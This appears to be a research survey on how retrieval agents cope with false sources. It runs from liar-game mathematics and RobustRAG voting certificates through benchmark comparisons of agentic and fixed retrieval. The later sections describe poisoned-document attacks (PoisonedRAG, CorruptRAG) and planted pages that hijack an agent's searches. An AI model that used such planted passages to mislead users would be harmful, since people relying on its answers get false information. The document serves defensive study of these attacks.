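Mathematicians have studied false answers through a version of Twenty Questions. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions, some of which may be answered falsely. Alfréd Rényi devised the game in 1961 and Stanisław Ulam popularised it in the 1970s, according to the mathematics website Theorem of the Day. Ulam's version has a million objects and one answer may be wrong, according to WordDisk's *Ulam's game*.

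If the answerer is honest, 20 questions are enough to identify one of 1,048,576 (2^20) candidates, because each question can halve those that remain. If one answer may be false, the questioner could repeat each question until two answers agree, which takes at most 41 questions, but a better method needs only 25.

A counting argument, which Spencer (2003), in *LIAR!*, states for any number of lies, shows why 24 are too few. With Q questions and at most one lie, each object can produce Q + 1 sequences of answers: one in which every answer is true, and one for each place where the lie could fall. Two objects must never share a sequence, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. There are only 2^Q sequences to go round:

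- With 24 questions, a million objects need 25,000,000 sequences, but only 16,777,216 exist.
- With 25 questions, they need 26,000,000, and 33,554,432 exist.

To do it in 25 questions, the questioner uses 20 to identify the object and five as checks. In each check, the questioner asks whether an odd number of the true answers to a chosen group of the first 20 questions are "yes". The groups are chosen so that a lie in any of the 25 answers makes a different combination of checks fail. Five checks have 32 possible combinations of pass and fail, enough to show which answer was a lie or that none was. Theorem of the Day gives a smaller example, in which seven questions identify one of 16 numbers despite a lie.

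With a million objects and one lie, the questioner can write down all 25 questions beforehand, so choosing each question based on the last answer does not reduce the number needed.

### The three thresholds

Choosing begins to matter when the number of lies can grow with the number of questions. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, let the answerer lie up to a fixed fraction r of the time. Below a certain value of r, the questioner can always identify the object, and the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of objects. Above it, no number of questions guarantees success once there are enough objects. The threshold depends on the rules:

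| When the answerer sees the questions | How the rules limit lies | Threshold for r |
|---|---|---|
| All of them before answering any | Over the whole game | 1/4 |
| One at a time | Over the whole game | 1/3 |
| One at a time | After every answer | 1/2 |

Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991) also analyze the exact thresholds in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*. At 1/4 in the first game, the questioner can still win but needs a number of questions proportional to the number of objects. At 1/3 and 1/2 in the other two games, the answerer wins unless there are very few objects.

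The threshold of 1/4 comes from comparing pairs of objects. Once the questions are fixed, each object has its own list of true answers. If two lists differ in 40 places, the answerer can lie in 20 of them and produce a list that fits both objects equally well. To rule this out, the questioner needs every pair of lists to differ in more than 2rQ of the Q places. But a single question separates at most about half of all pairs, which it does when half the objects have the answer "yes". In a large collection, the average pair therefore differs in no more than about half the places, so 2r must be below 1/2, which means r must be below 1/4.

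When the questioner chooses as she goes, she can investigate a suspicious answer immediately. Dhagat and colleagues describe a strategy for this. Suppose earlier answers have narrowed the object down to a range. The questioner asks whether it is in the left half and hears "no", then asks about the right half and hears "no" again. These two answers and the one that established the range can't all be true, so she discards all three and goes back a step. Each discarded set contains at least one lie, so a lie wastes at most three questions. If fewer than a third of the answers are lies, some questions are always left over for progress. The number of questions needed rises steeply near that threshold. For a million objects, it is about 160 if a quarter of the answers may be false, and about 410 if 30% may be.

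No strategy for choosing questions can tolerate lies in more than a third of the answers. While three objects remain possible, the answerer gives whichever answer is true of at least two of them, so each answer counts against at most one object. Ruling out the first object uses up a third of the questions. The remaining two-thirds, shared between the other two objects, are too few to rule out either, ignoring some complications with rounding.

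A limit on the total also allows the answerer to tell all its lies early. In a game with 100 questions and 30 permitted lies, the first 30 answers could all be false. If the limit instead applies to the fraction of lies after every answer, the answerer must give enough true answers before each lie. The questioner can then repeat a question until one of the two answers would require more lies than the rules allow. This works whenever the permitted fraction of lies is below 1/2. If half the answers can be lies, the answerer can say "yes" and "no" equally often, and repeating the question never reveals which is true.

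The first two games are rough models of fixed-order delivery and agent-driven retrieval. On that reading, choosing its questions lets an agent cope with a third of its answers being false instead of a quarter. In the fixed case, the attacker knows every query in advance. The advantage is real but not huge. The agent may not need to choose every question separately. *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel* (Dumitriu and Spencer, 2005) proves that in a related liar game, when the game is large, a questioner who asks in just two batches does almost as well as one who chooses each question separately. This is mildly encouraging for agents that submit their queries in batches.

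The thresholds also depend on being able to ask any yes-or-no question about the object. Dhagat and colleagues considered a questioner who chooses as she goes but can only ask about one binary digit of the object's number at a time. With Q questions and up to L lies, she can handle N objects only if

N ≤ 2^⌊(Q − L)/(L + 1)⌋

If 10% of the answers may be false, N can never exceed 512, however many questions she asks. The answerer wins by telling the truth about every digit except one and using all the allowed lies on that digit.

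An agent that looks up one field at a time is in a similar position, and the dealer only has to lie about the part number. The five check questions above could expose a lie like this because each combines several facts, but few websites can answer such questions.

### Checking one claim

An agent often has to judge a page with several claims but has time to check only one. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies this problem with a speaker who always wants a request accepted and a listener who wants to accept it only if it is justified. The speaker knows two facts, and the listener can verify only one of them.

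In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, each fact is a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the request is justified if the two scores add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker can check the first score and accept if it is at least 1/2, which gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Letting the speaker choose which score to show, but requiring it to be at least 2/3, reduces the error rate to 1/6, and they prove that no other rule does better.

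Their proof uses what they call the L-principle. Suppose an employer wants to hire only people who did well in both of their last two jobs, but can call only one former employer. Of three applicants, one did well in both jobs, one only in the first and one only in the second. The applicant who did well only in the first job can claim to have done well in both, and a call to the first employer won't expose the lie. Whatever rule the employer uses, the error probabilities for these three applicants add up to at least 1. Even so, the best rule for two facts errs at most a third of the time overall.

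Choosing at random which fact to check can sometimes lower the error rate. In another example with three yes-or-no facts, the request is justified if at least two are true. The speaker names two facts and the listener checks one of them at random. This gives an error rate of 3/16, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without randomness.

An agent could apply both ideas by letting a page's author nominate the best evidence, holding that evidence to a high standard, and choosing some checks unpredictably. However, in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the listener always learns the truth from a check. An agent that checks the dealer's renumbering claim against another page the dealer wrote gains no independent evidence.

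### Voting across passages

Another approach is to accept that some passages are false and limit how much each can affect the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. In RobustRAG's simplest form, the model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, and the system combines the answers. A planted passage, whether it contains a false claim or an instruction to the model, affects only the answer that the model writes from it.

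For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a majority vote. Say an agent asks whether there is a recall on CP-2207 and retrieves ten honest passages, seven of which lead to "yes" and three to "no". An attacker who plants one passage adds a "no" and pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage out of the top ten. If that passage was a "yes", the vote becomes 6–4, and "yes" still wins. Two planted passages could tie the vote at 5–5.

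The certificate uses this count to guarantee that the answer is safe if, among the honest passages that would remain, the winner's lead is larger than the number of planted passages. With one planted passage, the remaining vote is 6–3, and a lead of three is more than one. With two, it is 5–3, and a lead of two is not enough. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

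Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for plain RAG. RobustRAG could also guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions whatever the attacker planted, within the assumed limit, while plain RAG could not guarantee any. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all long outdated, but the counting argument doesn't depend on the model's ability.

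The guarantee covers only how the system answers from the retrieved passages. Xiang and colleagues mostly assume that one passage in ten is malicious, which they consider realistic for a search engine the attacker can't control. They say the problem is solvable only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones.

### Eight searches in a row

The certificate doesn't carry over to an agent that searches repeatedly. Suppose each round gives a sound result with probability 0.95, that the rounds are independent, and that the agent needs all eight to be sound. The probability of that is

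0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

About a third of runs would contain at least one bad result. To get the whole chain right 95% of the time, each round would have to be sound about 99.4% of the time.

Dropping the assumption that rounds are independent doesn't restore the guarantee. If each round is sound 95% of the time, the probability that all eight are sound can be anywhere from 60%, if the failures all fall in different runs, to 95%, if they fall in the same ones. This calculation ignores that an agent may recover from a bad result by noticing a contradiction later.

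More seriously, a bad result can make later rounds worse. In the first search, perhaps one passage in ten comes from the dealer. If the agent believes it and searches for CP-2290 next, most of the results may come from the dealer, because hardly anyone else has written about a part number he made up. The assumption behind the certificate then fails in the second round, and a majority vote would confirm the lie.

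Reading each passage separately also works poorly for chained questions, because the answer may not be in any single document, as in the pump example. RobustRAG can have the model read passages in groups, but larger groups mean fewer votes, and one planted passage can corrupt its whole group.

### When a source suggests the next question

In the liar game, the answerer can only say "yes" or "no". The questioner knows all the possible objects from the start and follows her own strategy. A web page can also introduce a new possibility or propose the next query, which makes trajectory hijacking possible. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only a made-up criterion for comparing products.

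This undermines the argument for the threshold of 1/3. In that strategy a lie wastes at most three questions, because the questioner keeps testing it until they get either the truth or a contradiction. The dealer's lie may never produce a contradiction, because every accurate database will show no recall for CP-2290. The agent could search for that number 20 more times and get a true answer each time. Fewer than 5% of its answers would then be false, far below any of the thresholds, but it would still tell the firm that the pump is fine.

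The limit on lies is another difficulty. In the game, the rules set a limit that the questioner knows, but nothing limits how many false pages an attacker can publish. Repeating a question also helps less than it does in the game, where the answerer uses up another lie each time it repeats a false answer. A search engine will return the same false page again without the attacker doing anything more.

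The game is too pessimistic in other respects. Its thresholds assume that the agent must be certain of the answer and that its opponent makes the best possible use of every lie. An agent can often settle for a probable answer, and Luo and colleagues argue that realistic attackers usually don't know the user's exact queries or which model the agent runs on.

An agent can also regain some of the game's protection by adding a suggested query to its own plan. In the pump case, if the agent looks up both part numbers, the dealer's lie causes only one extra lookup. This works only when there are few suggestions, because a page can contain any number of them and the agent's search budget is limited.

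## Experiments with honest sources: chosen retrieval against fixed delivery

The liar game assumes a questioner who never wastes a question or forgets an answer. Real agents do both, even when every source is honest, so only experiments can show whether the benefits of choosing what to retrieve outweigh the drawbacks.

### Four parts of the job

Ferrazzi and colleagues tested an agent against their enhanced pipeline, with both searching the same collections. They compared how well each system decided whether to search, worded the query and picked the best documents, and how much each gained from a stronger model.

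On finance and English grammar questions, the agent was slightly better than the router at deciding whether to search. On FEVER, the set of claims to verify, it was much worse because it searched too little. It searched for only 49.3% of the claims that needed it, against 84.4% for the router, and its overall score implies that about 94% of the searches it did run were appropriate. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the poor result to unnecessary searches, but their figures don't support that explanation.

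They scored the query wording by the ranking it produced, using a measure called nDCG@10. If a question has one relevant document, and the search puts it at position i in the top ten, the score is

nDCG@10 = 100 × log 2 / log(1 + i)

The pipeline always searched with a made-up answer written by GPT-4o, while the agent could reword the question as it liked. On a scale where first place earns 100, second place 63 and third place 50, the agent averaged 55.6 over four datasets, the pipeline 52.8 and plain RAG 50.3. Most of the agent's lead over the pipeline came from Natural Questions, a set of general questions. On the finance and grammar collections, plain RAG with the user's own words beat both the agent and the pipeline.

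The pipeline used a re-ranker, a small model that scores each retrieved document against the question, to pick out the best documents. Re-ranking and rewording together raised the average score on two datasets from 45.5 to 49.5. The agent could search again instead, but it did so only 10% of the time, and 53% of the documents those searches returned were ones it already had. It scored 43.9, below plain RAG.

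Larger models helped both designs about equally. The agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline and took 1.5 times as long. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest combining the two designs, using an agent to route and reword questions and a re-ranker to sort the results.

### As the collection grows

The size of the collection can reverse the result. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a collection of 1,144 documents from a fictional company and added more in 27 steps, until it held 511,959. The 500 questions and the relevant documents stayed the same, as did a set of "traps", documents on the right topic that give the wrong version, date or decision. Every system used the same model, Qwen3.6-27B.

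Wang and colleagues tested a fixed system that searched once with BM25 and gave the model the top five passages. BM25 is a long-established method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. They also tested a fixed system that searched by meaning. The agent had no index, but it could list folders, search for an exact string and open files, with up to 80 model calls per question. An answer earned credit for covering the required facts only if it was correct.

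| Documents | BM25 | File-searching agent | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

At the smallest size, the agent's lead is within the margin of error, and the agent used 39 times as many tokens as BM25. At full size, it ran out of calls on 31% of questions, but its accuracy also fell on the questions where it stayed within the limit.

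The agent's string search probably explains much of the decline. It returned at most 30 file names, so a common phrase in half a million documents could easily match far more files than the agent ever saw. Wang and colleagues checked this by giving the agent BM25 instead. They forced its first search to use the original question, so it began with exactly the same five passages as the fixed system. On 150 questions, with the full collection:

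| System | Score | Found at least one relevant document | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 54.8 | 71.6% | 5,800 |
| File-searching agent | 36.9 | 39.0% | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 69.4 | 78.0% | 101,000 |

So the agent's problem was its search tool. When the file-searching agent found a relevant document, it scored 85.9, compared with 73.8 for BM25 alone on the questions where BM25 found one. An agent performed best at full size, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

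The results also depend on the software around the model. On the smallest collection, the same model searching the same files scored 86.3 in Wang and colleagues' own harness and 43.9 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, though each harness kept its own stopping limit. The questions also suited BM25, because they often used the same distinctive words as the documents. When Wang and colleagues reworded them, the file-searching agent led by 9.4 points on the smallest collection and by 7.1 on one about twice the size. They did not test the reworded questions on the large collections, so the agent might keep its lead as collections grow if users don't know the company's vocabulary.

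### Better rankings at a higher price

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a standard search system on questions that share few words or surface meanings with the documents they need, such as a maths problem whose solution depends on a particular theorem. The standard system ran one ordinary search by meaning. The agent started with the results of that same search and could search again any number of times before returning a ranked list.

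With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent raised nDCG@10 from 64.4 to 69.2 on ViDoRe v3, a set of business documents, and from 38.3 to 50.8 on BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning. But averaged over Opus and a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b, the agent took 107 seconds and used 764,000 input tokens per query on ViDoRe v3, while the standard search took 0.67 seconds and used no language model tokens.

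The agent helped most when the search tool was weak. With gpt-oss-120b and the better search model for each benchmark, the agent added only 2 to 3 points. With a weaker search model, it added 6.6 points on ViDoRe v3 and 14.3 on BRIGHT. A developer with a poor search tool can therefore add an agent or improve the tool, and improving the tool may be much cheaper per query.

A specialised system can also beat an agent on the task the system was built for. INF-X-Retriever scored 63.4 on BRIGHT, against the agent's 50.9 in the leaderboard comparison. But on ViDoRe v3 it scored 51.0, and 62.3 with the agent's own search model, both below the standard search. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues used the same agent, unchanged, on both benchmarks. All these scores measure how well documents are ranked, not how many more questions a user would get answered correctly.

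### Reading a text or inspecting it with code

A recursive language model keeps a long text outside its context and examines it by writing code. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compares this approach with giving a model the whole text to read in order. The comparison is unusually clean because both systems have the same information available.

Suppose the repair firm wants to know how many pump failures in ten years of service reports came from a leaking seal. The method would work like this:

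1. Software stores the reports as a variable in a Python session. The model sees the question, the length of the text, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for using the session.
2. The model writes code to print a sample, sees how the reports are laid out, and splits the text into separate reports.
3. It writes a loop that sends each report to another model, asks whether a leaking seal caused the failure, and stores the answers in a list. These requests are sub-calls.
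4. It counts the positive answers with more code. Only a short extract of anything the code prints goes into the model's context.
5. It puts the answer in a designated variable, and the software returns it.

A recursion depth of 0 allows no sub-calls. At depth 1, sub-calls go to ordinary models. At greater depths, the called models can open Python sessions and make their own sub-calls.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for sub-calls. Two of their tests used texts short enough for GPT-5 to read in full. OOLONG requires a model to label almost every entry in a 131,000-token text and then combine the labels. OOLONG-Pairs requires the model to consider almost every *pair* of entries in a 32,000-token text.

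| Method | OOLONG score | Average cost | OOLONG-Pairs score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads everything | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 56.5 | $1.10 | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

On OOLONG, inspecting the text with code but no sub-calls was worse than reading it directly. Every entry matters in this task, and code alone can't judge what an entry means, so a model without sub-calls has to rely on keywords. Sub-calls let a model read every entry, a few at a time. On OOLONG-Pairs, code helps a great deal even without sub-calls, because a loop can go through thousands of pairs without missing any.

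The advantage depends on length. In tests on texts of increasing size, the depth-1 system consistently beat GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens.

Another test used 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 0 only because it cannot read that much text. The depth-1 system answered 91.3% of the questions correctly, against 70.5% for an agent that summarised documents as its context filled up and 51.0% for one that searched with BM25. However, OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0% when it could inspect the documents in a file. On this task, the gain seems to come from keeping the text outside the context, with recursion adding little.

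Deeper recursion was less reliable with another model, Qwen3-Coder. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, although its score on the 1,000-document test rose. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often wrote code with syntax errors, which spread through the sub-calls.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tried to reproduce the results with two other open models. The simpler test was finding one phrase hidden in unrelated text.

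| Model and test | Reads everything | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, hidden phrase | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, hidden phrase | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

On the hidden-phrase test, DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. In one failure, the question asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, and DeepSeek answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics. (The printed question asks for the magic numbers "for unknown", which looks like a placeholder that nobody filled in, so the model may not deserve all the blame.)

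These results are weaker evidence than they look. Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the OOLONG losses between depths 1 and 2 amount to one or two questions per model. DeepSeek scored 0 because it wrote long explanations instead of answers in the required format, so its apparent gain at depth 1 is a poor measure of how well it read. Some of the recursive failures were also format errors, such as when Kimi K2 returned lines of code instead of an answer. The fall from 100 to 70 and Kimi's loss at depth 1 are harder to dismiss. Wang's OOLONG texts had at most about 65,000 tokens, half the length of those in the original comparison, and Kimi could evidently read them well without help.

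### Choosing which evidence to pay for

In Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Knowledge Is Not Free*, the agent chose how much to spend on evidence. They sorted web passages into three tiers, at a cost of 0, 1 or 4, to represent free, low-cost and restricted sources. Fixed selectors then chose up to 30 passages for each question. One of them, for example, maximised total relevance within a budget B:

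maximise Σ v_i x_i, subject to Σ c_i x_i ≤ B

Here v_i is the relevance of passage i, c_i is its cost, and x_i is 1 if the selector takes it and 0 if it doesn't. The agent instead picked a tier, read one passage from it, and decided whether to continue, with a budget of 20.

The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference answer. The model is Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | Best fixed selector | Agent | Passages the agent read, on average |
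|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 45.19 | 49.93 | 2.47 |
| HotpotQA | 40.90 | 30.34 | 6.35 |

The difference comes from what the agent could choose. It could choose the tier and when to stop, but every search used the user's original question. Many of the Natural Questions need only one fact, which is likely to be in one of the passages closest to the question, so an agent that stops there avoids reading the rest. Simply giving the model fewer passages didn't work as well, with a best score of 40.09, so deciding the number separately for each question seems to help.

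A HotpotQA question that needs two articles may not name the subject of the second one. An agent that can't reword its query can only move down the same list of results. The fixed selectors used the same query, but with up to 30 passages they were more likely to include the second article. Wu and colleagues suggest that these questions need rewording or splitting into parts. Their HotpotQA result is therefore a poor guide to how agents that can write their own queries would perform.

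The agent's win on Natural Questions is also uncertain. The experiment used only 100 questions per dataset, and the margin of error on the agent's score is 8.65 points, nearly twice its lead. When Wu and colleagues raised the budget from 20 to 30, the agent still used only about 1 on average, but its score fell to 45.20, level with the best fixed selector. These results suggest that the agent matched the fixed selectors with far less evidence. Llama-3.1-8B read more, using 12.54 passages to score 46.77.

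A larger budget didn't reliably help the fixed selectors either. With Qwen3-8B on medical exam questions, a selector that ranked passages only by relevance scored 84 with a budget of 5 and 79 with a budget of 30, even though the most expensive tier included medical textbooks.

### The order of the passages

A fixed system that supplies 30 passages also has to put them in some order. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input and much worse when it was in the middle. *TimeStampEval* (2025) recounts this and similar results from the same period, including a test in which Claude 2.1 recalled only 27% of hidden facts. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) gives the common explanation that models put too much weight on tokens at either end of the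 context, whatever those tokens mean.

Position bias is much weaker in the best current models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers five languages and models from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, reports a pronounced effect in models below 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 were much less affected. *TimeStampEval* cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4.1 can find a hidden fact anywhere in a million tokens, but finding one odd sentence is easier than combining several ordinary ones.

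The effect of a document's position also depends on the model's design. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, placed one document containing the answer at different positions among a fixed set of nine others. Transformers, the design behind most language models, did better when the document was near the beginning or the end, while state-space models, an alternative design, did better only when it was near the end.

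Position may matter less in practice than in these tests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the effect becomes marginal in practical RAG, because a bad position also reduces the influence of distracting passages. For a fixed pipeline with a small model, putting the strongest passages first or last is still a simple precaution. An agent has less control over the order, since each new result normally goes at the end of its context, leaving earlier results in the middle.

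### What the agent never finds

An agent can answer correctly from everything it has read and still have missed something important. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SeekerGym*, measured this by giving an agent the opening summary of a Wikipedia article or a survey of machine learning research, and asking it to find the rest by searching. If the document has N passages, the agent's completeness is

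c = number of passages found / N

The best of six models found 42.5% of the passages from Wikipedia articles, and the best result for the surveys was 29.2%.

Part of the problem was how the agents kept track of their work. The open model GPT-oss-20b found 30.2% of the Wikipedia passages when its context held the full history of queries and results, but 42.5% when the software kept only one copy of each passage. With the full history, the agents' queries became repetitive after a few steps. When the models were given an outline of the article with the missing passages marked, GPT-oss-20b found 50.8% and the best model found 57.6%.

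The search tool was fairly strict, which lowered the scores. It returned only passages whose similarity to the query was above 0.65, and even a very specific query about a Maserati's acceleration and weight scored only 0.697 against the passage that answered it. Most of the models were also small or old, so current ones might do better.

Kim and colleagues had no fixed pipeline for comparison, so their results don't show that agents miss more than fixed delivery does. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that agents miss less. Their file-searching agent scored 56 on questions that required a complete set of facts from a collection of 42,587 documents, while BM25 scored 27, though BM25 supplied only five passages.

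Kim and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their own completeness, and scored the estimates ĉ with

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average true completeness. A perfect set of estimates scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Four of the six models scored below 0, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about −1.5. All six tended to overestimate when they had found almost nothing, which is when stopping does the most damage.

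Kim and colleagues put error bars on each model's estimates by comparing them with known answers and finding the margin that covered about 90% of the errors. Even for the best model, GPT-oss-120b, that margin was 38 percentage points on Wikipedia. If the model estimates that it has found half the passages, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

### Extra computation, and when each design wins

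Most of the agents that beat a fixed system also used more computation, which could have improved the results by itself.

| Comparison | What both systems shared | How the agent's computation differed |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrazzi and colleagues | Document collections | 3.3 times the input tokens |
| Wang and colleagues, agent with BM25 against BM25 alone | Model, search index, first five passages | About 17 times the tokens |
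| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues | Search model, document collections | A large language model, where the standard search had none |
| Zhang and colleagues, depth 1 against reading in full | Text, main model | About 3 times the cost on OOLONG, twice on OOLONG-Pairs |
| Wu and colleagues | Passages, search method, model | Several model calls, but far fewer passages |

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues' comparison has the most serious problem because it lacks a fairer baseline, a fixed pipeline in which the same language model re-ranks a long list of results. Token counts don't fully explain the gains, since Opus 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b used almost the same number of input tokens on ViDoRe v3 and Opus gained more than twice as much.

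On Wang and colleagues' smallest collection, BM25 scored 83.0 with ten passages and, in separate runs, 81 to 82 with five. The agent with BM25 scored 90.1, so supplying more passages probably accounts for only a small part of its advantage there. On OOLONG, GPT-5 might recover some of its 12-point deficit by reading the text three times and taking a vote. That seems very unlikely to work on OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5 scored 0.1.

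Extra attempts can also fail to improve results. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Toward Agentic RAG for Ukrainian*, had a small model reword its question or try again when its confidence was low. They report that this raised answer accuracy from 63% to 81% in a competition but lowered the score for finding the right page. Under the competition's formula, those figures would give a total of 0.791, but the reported total is 0.744. Swapping the answer and page scores gives exactly 0.744, so the two were probably swapped in the paper. If so, answer accuracy fell slightly and the page score didn't change.

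Fixed delivery is better for routine lookups in which the question and the document share distinctive words, especially if answers have to be fast and cheap. It also has an advantage when the answer isn't in the collection. Wang and colleagues found that the one-search systems tended to decline such questions, while an agent that kept searching could commit to an unsupported answer.

Letting an agent choose what to retrieve is worth the extra effort when one result supplies the search terms for the next, when sources conflict, when the answer needs a full set of facts, or when the search tool is weak. For a single long text, reading in order is fine if the model can do so reliably, but code and sub-calls help when the text is too long or almost every line matters. For a large collection, the strongest evidence favours running a ranked search on the user's question first, then letting an agent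 decide whether to look further.

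## Experiments with planted documents: does choosing what to read protect the agent?

Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, the best-known early attack with poisoned documents, in conditions that gave the model little chance to protect itself. They published it in 2025 as an attack on plain RAG. Korn says each planted text combines a passage that states the attacker's answer as fact with wording that makes the search tool rank the text highly for the target question. Zou and colleagues planted five of these texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded across several models and question sets.

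If all five texts rank as intended, the model reads five passages that support the same false answer and none that contradict it. A careful person with only those five passages would probably give the same answer. So this mostly tests whether a model accepts what it reads. Testing its judgment requires including some accurate passages.

CorruptRAG, another attack from 2025, plants only one document per question. The document presents the correct answer as an error from older sources and the false answer as the latest information, much as the dealer's page does with the pump's part number. The paper reports success rates of 95% and 97% for two versions of the attack, but again only against plain RAG.

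### One planted document, four designs

Korn tested whether other designs resist this attack better. He used 921 factual questions from Natural Questions, and chose only those for which an ordinary search of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages returned a relevant document in the top ten. Every design used the same model, GPT-5-mini:

- Plain RAG read the top ten passages and answered.
- The agent could search as often as it liked, with ten passages per search, and could open individual documents.
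- The recursive language model, which inspects a long text with code, got every passage from each Wikipedia article that appeared in the top 100 results. This was typically about 2,600 passages.
- A debate system called MADAM-RAG gave each of the top ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies answered, read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds, and then another copy wrote the final answer.

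Korn ran each design with no attack, with a plain false passage, and with a CorruptRAG passage promoting the same false answer. He counted an attack as successful if the response contained the attacker's answer and didn't give the correct one. The success rates below cover only questions where the design answered correctly without an attack and retrieved the planted passage when attacked.

| Design | Accuracy with no attack | Success of plain false passage | Success of CorruptRAG passage |
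|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |

The first three designs were about equally accurate without an attack, so the agent's advantage over plain RAG doesn't come from answering questions better in general. The agent was also fairly fast, with a median time of 11.0 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for plain RAG and 79.5 for the recursive model.

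However, these success rates include many answers that present both possibilities without choosing between them. The debate system shows this most clearly. Across all 921 questions, the CorruptRAG attack succeeded against it 51.9% of the time, or about 478 times, but Korn classified only 14 of its answers as wrong. Most of the other "successes" must have been hedged answers. His counts allow a different comparison, in which the column for right answers is what remains after subtracting the others:

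| Design, under the CorruptRAG attack | Right | Hedged | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 16.5% | 10.9% | 0.1% | 72.5% |
| Agentic RAG | 51.5% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 29.3% |
| Recursive language model | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 29.2% |
| Debate | 26.9% | 52.2% | 19.4% | 1.5% |

By this measure, the agent does far better than plain RAG, but it gives a wrong answer about as often as the recursive model, even though the recursive model's attack success rate is much lower than the agent's. The recursive model's advantage is that it gives the right answer where the agent hedges. Whether that matters depends on the user. The repair firm would probably prefer "one page says the part has been renumbered, but the register lists the old number" to a confident all-clear.

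The debate system almost never gave a wrong answer because it rarely gave a definite one. Even without an attack, it hedged on 29.6% of questions and did not answer 11.7%. Korn cautions that his version differs from the original, which used other models and performed much better, so these results are weak evidence about debate in general.

### Being found and being believed

The search tool returned the CorruptRAG passage for almost every question, whereas the designs that retrieve ten passages at a time found the plain false one for only about 61.5% of questions. The CorruptRAG passage is also more persuasive to a model that reads it.

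Korn separated the two effects. Let Q be the questions for which a design retrieved the planted passage in both experiments. Any difference in success on these questions must come from what the passages contain:

effect of being believed = success of CorruptRAG on Q − success of the plain passage on Q

The effect of being found is the rest of the gap between the two attacks over all 921 questions. In percentage points:

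| Design | Total gap | From being found | From being believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 50.2 | 18.0 | 32.2 |
| Agentic RAG | 34.5 | 4.3 | 30.2 |
| Recursive language model | 8.4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| Debate | 17.7 | 19.5 | −1.8 |

Making a planted passage easier to find adds little to an attack on the agent, because a plain false passage seldom fools it. But once the agent has read the passage, a claim that other sources are out of date works almost as well on it as on plain RAG. Searching again does little to counter this claim, because honest pages that repeat the supposedly outdated answer fit the attacker's story that old errors are everywhere.

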